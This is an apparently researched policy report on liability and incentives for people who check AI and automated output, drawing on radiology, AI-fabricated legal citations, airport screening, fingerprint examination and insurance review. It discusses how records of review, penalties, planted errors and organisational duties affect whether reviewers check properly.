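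The developer of a specialised tool may owe its own duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The cancers that the software missed in the eye-tracking study fit this description, because NHS readers caught fewer of them when they were using it. A developer that has read such research would find it harder to argue that human review was bound to catch the tool's mistakes. Mandagere notes that the statement cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), as an example of dividing liability between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product.

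Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the taskforce's general view that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself. This gives developers another reason to insist on human verification, even if the customer bought the system to avoid it. Courts would have to look at how people use the product as well as the manual.

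Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but in England it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. The Law Commission is reviewing this. The EU has already widened its definition of a product to include software and AI systems, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

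Even where the law allows a claim against the maker, the claimant has to prove the defect. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers gives the example of a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but probably can't access the software, and the company that made the faulty part may be in another country.

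## Does the threat of liability make people check better?

Negligence law encourages care by making people pay for the harm they carelessly cause. But a careless reviewer pays only if the victim sues and can prove what went wrong. The reviewer can therefore reduce the risk of having to pay either by checking properly or by making a poor check look like a good one. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) argues that theorists of law enforcement have largely ignored the second option. A penalty discourages people from breaking a rule, but it also encourages those who still break it to do more to avoid getting caught.

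### A fifty-cent note

In the invented example for the Hand formula, a five-minute check of each output costs $10 and avoids $40 of expected harm compared with a glance. Suppose nobody keeps records, and a reviewer who only glances has a 70% chance of paying for any harm the check would have prevented. Glancing then costs $28 per output in expected damages, so a reviewer who cares only about money will do the $10 check.

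Now suppose the reviewer can write a short note for each item, saying that they considered the machine output and agree with it. The note takes 50 cents' worth of time. It makes carelessness harder to prove, so the chance of having to pay falls to 20%.

| Per item | Cost of reviewing | Expected damages | Reviewer's total | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance, no note | $0 | $28 | $28 | $60 |
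| Five-minute check, no note | $10 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| Glance and note | $0.50 | $8 | $8.50 | $60 |
| Five-minute check and note | $10.50 | $0 | $10.50 | $20 |

The cheapest choice for the reviewer is now to glance at the output and write the note, although the check would still prevent $40 of harm. The note costs the reviewer 50 cents and saves them $20. With the note in the file, the check costs $10 and saves the reviewer only another $8. The reviewer doesn't have to lie in the note, since they did look at the output and do agree with it.

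### When checking pays again

The check saves the reviewer money if

q × H > C

where q is the chance that a careless reviewer has to pay for preventable harm, H is the preventable harm per item, and C is the cost of the check. With H at $40 and C at $10, q has to be above 25%. If a court could compare the note with a computer log showing that the file was open for six seconds, q might rise from 20% to 30%, and the check would save $12. If judges treated the existence of a note as proof of care, as Edelman found some judges did with employers' grievance procedures, q would fall further.

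The result also depends on which harm a careless reviewer has to pay for. The table assumes that courts can identify the errors a proper check would have caught and make the reviewer pay only for those. If courts can't identify them, every victim can argue that the check would probably have caught their error, because it catches two of every three that a glance misses. The reviewer would then risk paying for all $60 of harm. Even a 20% chance of that has an expected cost of $12, which makes the check barely worth doing. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, a survey of economic research on courts' mistakes, reports that scholars disagree about whether courts limit liability to the harm that proper care would have prevented. He suspects that they do when that harm is easy to identify.

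The table also assumes that courts never blame a careful reviewer. If they wrongly make careful reviewers pay for a fifth of the $20 of harm that even a proper check misses, being careful costs $4 more per item. A truthful record could save most of that, so a court that ignored records altogether would hurt careful reviewers too. Schwartz explains that when people choose whether to obey a rule, wrongly blaming those who obey and wrongly excusing those who don't both make obeying less attractive.

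Finally, the example assumes that whoever pays for the checking also pays the damages. A hospital that employs its radiologists and covers their claims does both. A doctor whose insurance premium stays the same however well they check has much less to gain from either the note or the check. Most reviewers also care about their patients, clients and reputations, so some will check properly even when they have no financial reason to.

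### More accurate machines and larger penalties

The machine in the example makes one error in 100 outputs. The check is worth its cost to society if errors are more common than one in 400. A reviewer with a 70% chance of paying gains from the check only if errors are more common than one in 280, and a reviewer with a note in the file gains only if they are more common than one in 80. At error rates between one in 400 and one in 80, including the machine's, the check is worth doing but the reviewer with a note has no financial reason to do it.

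Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a similar result about pay. In their model, a worker can correct a machine's answers or just submit them, and the employer rewards the worker only according to whether the final answers are right. If the machine errs with probability p, keeping up a given level of effort with a simple reward for each correct answer requires expected pay of at least

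K ÷ p

where K is a constant that depends on the effort. When errors become ten times rarer, this minimum becomes ten times higher. More complicated rewards based on accuracy can slow the growth but can't stop it. The way out, according to Yin and colleagues, is to plant known errors and pay a bonus for catching them, because the reward then depends on how many errors the employer plants.

Damages resemble pay that depends on whether an error gets through, so they also give a reviewer less reason to check as the machine becomes more accurate. This is not always a problem, because a more accurate machine needs less checking under the Hand formula. But it is a problem when the law requires a person to consider every case regardless, as California does for insurance denials.

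Larger penalties may not solve the problem, because reviewers can respond by making their cover-ups more convincing. In the example, preventable harm of $200,000 occurs once in every 5,000 items. Suppose that courts add a $40,000 penalty whenever they recognize that a note is false. Glancing and writing a note would then cost $10.10 per item, slightly more than an honest check. But if the reviewer spends another dollar on a more convincing record, and this cuts the chance of paying to 15%, the cost falls to $8.70, which is again less than the cost of an honest check. For this reason, Sanchirico doubts that sanctions do much to discourage cover-ups. He prefers procedures that make cover-ups harder by exploiting people's limited ability to keep a false story straight and the tendency of groups who share a secret to fall out.

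### Do people check more when they feel accountable?

Psychologists have studied whether accountability reduces automation bias, though not by threatening anyone with damages. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, provides a baseline. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that their other instruments were always right. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and they followed 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the others.

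Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for something narrower, such as how quickly they responded. Students in the first two groups missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. A hospital that judges its radiologists by scans per hour makes them accountable for speed, which does not help them find tumours.

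The effect was harder to produce in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps the added accountability had little effect because pilots already know they are responsible for the aircraft.

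In later work on an AI decision tool, people who learned that the system made errors scored higher on measures of how intensively they verified its output, but telling people that they were responsible had no such effect. A hospital might therefore get more from showing radiologists cancers that its software has missed than from another form stating that they are responsible.

Adding a second person may not help either. In another of Skitka and Mosier's studies, pairs of students made as many of these errors as students working alone. The EU's rule on facial recognition matches is stronger than having two people check together because it requires two separate checks.

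Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews experiments, most of which didn't involve machines, and helps explain when accountability works. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and if they don't know which answer the audience prefers. If they know the preferred answer, they tend to give it, and if they learn of the audience only after deciding, they tend to defend their decision.

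A possible lawsuit has some of the helpful features of accountability, since a reviewer knows in advance that an expert may examine their work. But a reviewer who has heard that judges look for a signed note knows what the audience wants. Lawsuits also usually follow bad outcomes, so a careless review that happens to miss nothing has no consequences. In a thesis, Wilkins finds "surprisingly little research" on how accountability works with modern technology.

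### Defensive medicine

Doctors face real lawsuits, and many say this changes how they practise. In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, and published the results in 2005. Of these doctors, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, meaning they sometimes ordered or avoided care mainly to reduce their risk of liability. The most common form was extra care, such as more tests or referrals to specialists. Of the doctors who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a scan that the patient didn't clinically need. In the previous three years, 42% had also restricted their practice, for example by avoiding risky procedures or patients who seemed likely to sue.

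The survey took place while malpractice insurance was expensive and politically controversial in Pennsylvania, so doctors had a reason to exaggerate. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied behaviour directly. For many years, American service members on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated in the same hospitals could, and so could service members treated at civilian hospitals. By comparing these groups, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

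This is better evidence than the survey for the claim that liability changes what doctors do. It also suggests that some of the extra care does patients little good, though the comparison could have missed a small benefit. The doctors were still subject to military discipline and had reputations to protect, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any accountability.

Schwartz describes one reason liability can produce too much care. If doctors are unsure where a court will draw the line and would have to pay for all the harm if they fall below it, doing more than necessary protects them. But this applies mainly to care that a court can see. An extra scan appears in the patient's file, whereas five more minutes studying the first scan may leave no trace. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit could therefore recommend more scans and read each one less carefully.

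Research is mixed on whether liability improves the quality of care. Michelle Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most found no association between the risk of malpractice liability and the quality or results of care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. This suggests that weaker liability leads to less careful treatment, perhaps because hospitals invest less in safety over time. Neither finding concerns doctors who check machine output.

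The threat may also be weaker than doctors think. Using New York hospital records from 1984, Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. If only 2% of the victims in the invented example made a claim, and every claim succeeded, the check would save the reviewer 80 cents per item, which would be too weak an incentive even without the note.

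### Warnings that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. Many overrides are sensible, since a patient may have taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overridden medication warnings of various kinds and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. The other 47% are a serious concern because doctors who dismiss warnings all day can easily dismiss an important one.

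Fear of liability is part of the reason for the excess warnings. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues explained in 2011 that software vendors and hospitals worry about being sued if they remove a warning and a patient is then hurt by the interaction it described. An unnecessary warning has almost no effect on the vendor, but it takes a few seconds and some attention from the doctor. Even if 98 of every 100 warnings are unimportant, the vendor can say it warned the doctor about the other two.

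The warnings also create a record that could be used against the doctor. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct flag, and jurors may react similarly to a doctor who overrides a warning that turns out to matter. If so, the warnings protect the vendor partly by shifting blame to the doctor.

Better design can help people check better. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals, one that sorted its drug interaction warnings by severity and one that displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They accepted all of the most severe warnings at the first hospital, where the software blocked the order, but only 34% at the second. Sorting may not have caused the whole difference, since the hospitals may have differed in other ways. But if it did, a hospital could improve doctors' attention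 to dangerous interactions without threatening them.

### False citations as a test of deterrence

Lawyers who file cases invented by AI are the most visible test of whether penalties work, because both the duty to check and the errors are clear. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions that discuss such errors. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in it in May 2025, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 by October 10, 2026.

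These totals include people without lawyers, who make up 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Vaquill also counted the American entries involving a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

Penalties have also grown since the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000. The largest amount in Vaquill's count of American lawyers is $110,204.38, which includes fees as well as penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeal court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

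Most lawyers still receive light penalties or none. The median amount in Vaquill's count is $3,000. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, and 116 record a professional sanction. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) reviewed federal cases under Rule 11, found fines on individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500, and concluded that the penalties are inconsistent and have failed to deter. By contrast, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because they are worse off if they don't. Its evidence is that courts impose sanctions and require certifications, which doesn't show how many lawyers check.

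A rough calculation suggests that fines of this size are enough on their own to justify searching for every citation, but not reading every case. In an experiment reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57% of its case citations. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations has an 87% chance of containing at least one false one. Suppose that courts catch half of the briefs with false citations, and that 27% of the lawyers they catch pay $3,000, in line with Vaquill's figures. Skipping all checks then costs about $350 per brief in expected fines. For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, searching for every citation at a minute each costs $150, while reading all 30 cases at half an hour each would cost $4,500.

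If these figures are roughly right, lawyers who file invented cases are taking a risk that isn't worth it. They may not expect errors, or may think that courts won't notice, and raising a fine they aren't thinking about would do little. But ignorance doesn't explain every case. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes one in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the problem was discovered.

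### Why the rising count doesn't settle it

The database counts decisions, not the share of briefs with false citations. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs written using AI in one year, and 1% contain a fake case. The next year they file 400,000, but sanctions have made them more careful and only 0.5% contain one. The number of briefs with fake cases would still rise from 1,000 to 2,000, even though lawyers were checking better.

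AI use has probably grown quickly. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose, and Thomson Reuters thinks the growing number of incidents likely reflects wider use. AI also makes it easier to sue without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that complaints flagged as AI-written contain more citations than others, but courts dismiss them more often. People who represent themselves may never have heard of *Mata*, so their cases are weak evidence of whether fining lawyers deters other lawyers.

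The tools have also changed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. A lawyer who checked as carefully as before could therefore let more errors through. The study used the default models in the free version of ChatGPT and predates the 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether the rise has continued.

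Courts and opponents are probably catching more errors too. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, according to the ABA Journal. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. His database also grows when he learns of older decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a slightly later total of 2,203 cases, with 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. That 939 is about 227 more than Bloomberg Government reported in the last days of 2025. If both figures come from Charlotin's database, as seems likely, almost a quarter of the earlier cases were added after 2025 ended.

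Some of these factors could also hide a failure of deterrence. Charlotin's database omits fake citations that no court noticed, and lawyers who learned to avoid obvious fakes could still misstate real cases, which is harder to detect. Courts can also rule months after a filing, so a September decision may concern a March brief that a fine in June couldn't have influenced.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a better method to study scientific papers. It compares the rate of references that match no known publication with the rate before language models became common, which allows for ordinary typing errors and incomplete databases. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of courts, which could take random briefs from each year since 2018, look up every citation and compare courts that imposed heavy penalties early with courts that didn't.

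### What the penalties reward

Courts have fairly consistently given lighter penalties to lawyers who are honest after an error. When the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, it wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In November, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

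Leniency towards people who admit their mistakes gives them less reason to cover up, which addresses part of Sanchirico's concern. But it also reduces the penalty for the original carelessness, so a lawyer who plans to apologise if anyone notices has less reason to check beforehand.

Courts may also give credit for policies and training. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but spared the firm. The training may well have prevented other errors. But if courts regularly spare firms that can produce a policy and training records, firms will have a reason to collect those documents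 whether or not their lawyers read the cases they cite.

### The missing numbers

Nobody has measured how much a record of review changes the chance that a careless reviewer has to pay. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no good evidence on how often courts make mistakes about care or how those mistakes affect behaviour. For machine output, the closest evidence is the mock-juror study of two readings, in which the second reading cut jurors' support for the patient from 74.7% to 52.9%. If a record cut a careless reviewer's chance of having to pay by the same proportion, the check in the invented example would still save about $21 and cost $10, so the incentive to check would remain. But if only 2% of victims claimed, the check would save about 60 cents without the record and 42 cents with it, which is less than its cost either way.

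An employer could measure the effect on reviewers directly by randomly assigning them to work without notes, to write a note for each item, or to write notes knowing that an expert will re-examine a sample of their work. It could then plant the same errors in every group's cases and count how many each group catches. The experiments on accountability counted errors but involved no damages, the research on defensive medicine involved real liability but not the checking of machine output, and the database of false citations has no comparison group.

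## What kind of standard would reward real checking?

Since about 2000, airports have tested the officers who read X-ray images of passengers' bags by sometimes adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to an image and recording whether the officer notices it. A court or regulator could ask for similar records of whether radiologists or claims reviewers catch planted errors. At present, these reviewers mostly have to show a signature or a note.

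### Planting errors

According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US aviation officials hoped that these fictional threats would make screeners more diligent. Real bombs are so rare that a careless screener could work for years without missing one. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did, partly because they looked at fewer objects in each image. Planted threats therefore give screeners practice as well as testing them.

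*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also caught more of the real weapons and dummy bombs that testers tried to smuggle through. An earlier study had found this link in one data set but not another. The machines at this airport did not detect explosives automatically, so the results concern attention more than automation bias.

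A score based on a few tests mostly reflects luck. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

so 200 images would give 0.82 and 400 would give 0.90. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. If errors in insurance claims behaved similarly, and an insurer planted them in 2.9% of cases as this airport did, a reviewer handling 50 claims a day would need 276 working days to see 400. A department of 20 reviewers would see that many in 14 days, so the test is much better suited to judging departments than individuals.

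Reviewers tested with planted errors may mainly learn to spot planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third looked artificial or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners also learn to recognise the images. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that average scores rose over the four years, making it harder to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 images at the start and 205 by the end. Buser suggests replacing around 10% of the images each year, but the airport said it already did that, so it probably needs to replace more.

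The scores still predicted who would catch real weapons, so these flaws are a reason to improve the test rather than drop it. A hospital could insert old scans of confirmed cancers that its software had missed among the scans its radiologists review, as long as the system removed each one before anyone treated a patient because of it. It would also have to count false alarms, since a radiologist who calls every scan suspicious catches every planted tumour. A court could also use the results to help decide causation. If a hospital's radiologists catch 80% of planted tumours like the one a patient had, the patient can argue that a proper reading would probably have found it. Planting errors is harder in hiring because hiring decisions often have no right answer.

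### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The standard could also require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. In one experiment, mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had first read the scan unaided, but the experiment did not test whether reading in that order catches more errors.

A similar rule requires FBI fingerprint examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. The FBI adopted it because of a mistake in 2004, when a database search for a print from the Madrid train bombings returned 20 candidates. Examiners matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, who spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched it to another man. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had started to see details in the blurred print that they had first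 noticed in Mayfield's. The rule addresses exactly this mistake, although one case can't show how many errors it prevents.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI in 2021. About 200 people chose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, using advice that was sometimes wrong. In some versions they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Overall, people followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when the software showed its advice and an explanation immediately. They also liked the more effective versions less.

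The main drawback of having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is the extra time. If deciding a claim unaided takes ten minutes and approving a recommendation takes one, 1,000 claims would take 167 hours instead of 17. An insurer could hide the machine's answer for only a random 10% of claims, which would add 15 hours. That would show how often its reviewers and its software disagree, but not how carefully the reviewers check the other 90%.

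### Limiting the workload

The EU also regulates how long airport screeners review images without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, quotes the rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. In a test that CASRA describes, screeners had 12 seconds for each image. At that pace they would see 100 images in 20 minutes.

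Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of other monotonous tasks, and tested it on professional screeners. In a laboratory, screeners who worked for an hour without a break detected threats as well as those who stopped every 20 minutes, but reported more distress. In a four-month airport trial, screeners could work for up to an hour but were free to stop when they felt tired, and they averaged about 35 minutes. Their detection rate fell over time only when they were working through images quickly, which was the case for about 15% of images. Because they could choose when to stop, the trial doesn't show what would happen if an employer made everyone work for an hour.

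These results suggest that pace matters more than the length of a session. The American rules on smear slides already limit pace as well as volume. A limit on hours alone can make people rush. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that American truck drivers broke the limits on hours less often after they had to install devices that record their driving time. But crashes did not fall, and drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding. A claims reviewer with shorter hours and the same quota would be under similar pressure to rush.

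Even a well-designed limit gives reviewers time to check without making them use it.

### Sampling the errors that remain

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud shows why a court might want to measure the results of review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had also reviewed.

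Human review seems to have helped, unless the reviewers handled easier cases. But a law that required only a human reviewer would have allowed this process, even though 44 of every 100 reviewed accusations were wrong. An auditor who re-examined 50 of those accusations would have expected to find 22 mistakes, more than enough to reveal the problem.

The food stamp program is a long-running test of this approach. Each American state re-examines a random sample of its decisions, federal staff recheck some of the sample, and states with persistently high error rates can face penalties. In 2017 Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska together paid more than $16 million to settle allegations that they had used a consultant's methods to keep errors out of the reported results. The federal government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because the data were unreliable. Document review has the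 same weakness when the company that benefits from a high recall figure also decides which sampled documents are relevant.

Sampling can also miss rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophically wrong, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including such an error. An organisation that measures its errors also creates evidence for the people who sue it. Many American states keep hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors out of malpractice trials for this reason, but that also hides useful evidence from patients. A court could give organisations less reason to avoid measuring their errors by treating a failure to sample as evidence of carelessness.

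### Holding the organisation responsible

When many reviewers make errors at a high rate, the cause is usually something none of them controls. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. The crew then accidentally transferred steering between stations and didn't notice, because the text showing which station had control was too small. The Navy charged the captain, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

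A duty on the organisation would expose whoever chooses the tools and sets the caseload to liability. Courts can do some of this under existing law. Wagner's article in Colorado Lawyer describes Colossus, a program that many insurers used in the late 1990s and early 2000s to value injury claims. Insurers called it advisory, but lawsuits and investigations revealed that staff were often under strong pressure to follow its figures. Courts treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct, and state regulators reached a settlement with Allstate over its use of Colossus. *Humans Outside the Loop* goes further and proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to people outside it, partly because contracts can protect AI companies from claims.

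Htin, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, proposes turning this into three duties:

1. An organisation that uses AI would have to design the reviewer's job around the limits of human attention. It would build in deliberate pauses, show when the system is uncertain and train people on the system's failures. Leaving this out to save money would be negligent if it led to harm.
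2. The developer would have to show that people can oversee its system. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk standard.
3. Both would have to keep monitoring the system, fix known faults and report serious failures to a central database, so that courts could estimate how likely a failure was.

Htin justifies the first duty by arguing that negligence law shouldn't demand attention that people cannot sustain. In 2021 the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned, and by the time the autopilot disengaged they could not recover. Simply requiring the next crew to watch harder would probably achieve little.

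The second duty is more likely to produce paperwork. Htin would let developers defend themselves with documents showing they had followed each step of a framework such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. This safe harbour would make the law more predictable, but a developer could complete every step and still sell a tool whose mistakes reviewers rarely catch. The defence would be more useful if the documents had to include results from tests of whether people catch the tool's mistakes.

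### Proving in advance that oversight works

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes requiring that kind of evidence before an agency can use an algorithm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for meaningful human input. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

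Green argues that most people can't reliably check machine output. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and more people stay in jail as a result.

Requiring oversight that doesn't work can make things worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame to junior staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision, then called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" when people objected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful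 only if it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

He would make the agency justify the algorithm in writing and show that its plan for human oversight works. Researchers would test how well people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

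Tests take time, and officials would keep deciding without the algorithm in the meantime. Green cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate and fairer than public servants, so delay could hurt people too. People may also be more careful in an experiment than in their daily work. The evidence on oversight is also mixed, since child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. That favours testing each system, which Green's plan allows, over assuming that oversight always fails.

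Green's evidence also conflicts with part of Htin's proposal. Htin would treat it as a breach of duty to use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions without visual explanations of what influenced its result. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, so a court that required explanations without testing them could make review worse.

### What is the reviewer there to do?

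Nobody can test whether review works without knowing its purpose. Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for seldom saying what the human should do, and identify nine possible roles. The tests in the last column are this report's suggestions, not theirs.

| Role | The person's job | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt decisions to unusual cases | Errors removed minus errors added |
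| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Unannounced drills |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Whether the reasons fit the case |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Whether they felt heard |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether the person could have changed it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted, or represent human values | Hard to devise |
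| Friction | Slow the system down | Time to object before a decision takes effect |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Number of jobs kept |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Whether they get the help they need |

These roles can conflict, because a reviewer who is there to take the blame has a reason to agree with the machine, which makes them worse at correcting it. Laws can also serve several purposes. The Social Science Research Council (2026) reports that American bills requiring human involvement are still spreading, and that labour advocates value them as protection against job losses. Such a law could protect jobs even if reviewers caught no errors.

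Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, because adding a capable person to a capable machine doesn't automatically combine their strengths.

### When the reviewer makes the results worse

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person to the AI tended to improve results when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate.

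| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* cites the hotel result as a reason to leave people out when they lower accuracy. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, reviewers probably lower accuracy on a growing number of tasks.

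The same thing happens outside laboratories. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who often overruled a hiring test chose workers who left sooner.

For decisions like these, item-level review is hard to justify as a way of correcting errors. In the hotel experiment, adding people to the AI produced 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews, and an employer would also have to pay for their time. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned humans from a loop, but they mention that the legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed such bans where a person would add error or bias. Where decisions need little discretion, Green would also let a well-tested algorithm make most of them by itself.

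Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, suggest involving humans only on appeal. The person affected may then supply a fact that the machine never had, such as proof that they have repaid a debt, which gives the reviewer a better chance of improving on the machine's answer than in routine review. But people can contest a decision only if they know about it, and in Michigan many never saw the questionnaire. Green adds that an appeal comes after the harm has started and that many people lack the means to make one. An organisation that relied on appeals would therefore also need to re-examine a random sample of the decisions nobody contested.

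Rare, very costly errors are a better reason to have people review decisions from the start. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions. One contains an error that would cost $1 million, and 100 contain errors that would cost $1,000 each. Reviewers correct 20 of the small errors, introduce 60 new ones and have a 10% chance of catching the large one. They make the decisions less accurate and add $40,000 in small losses, but they reduce the expected loss from the large error by $100,000.

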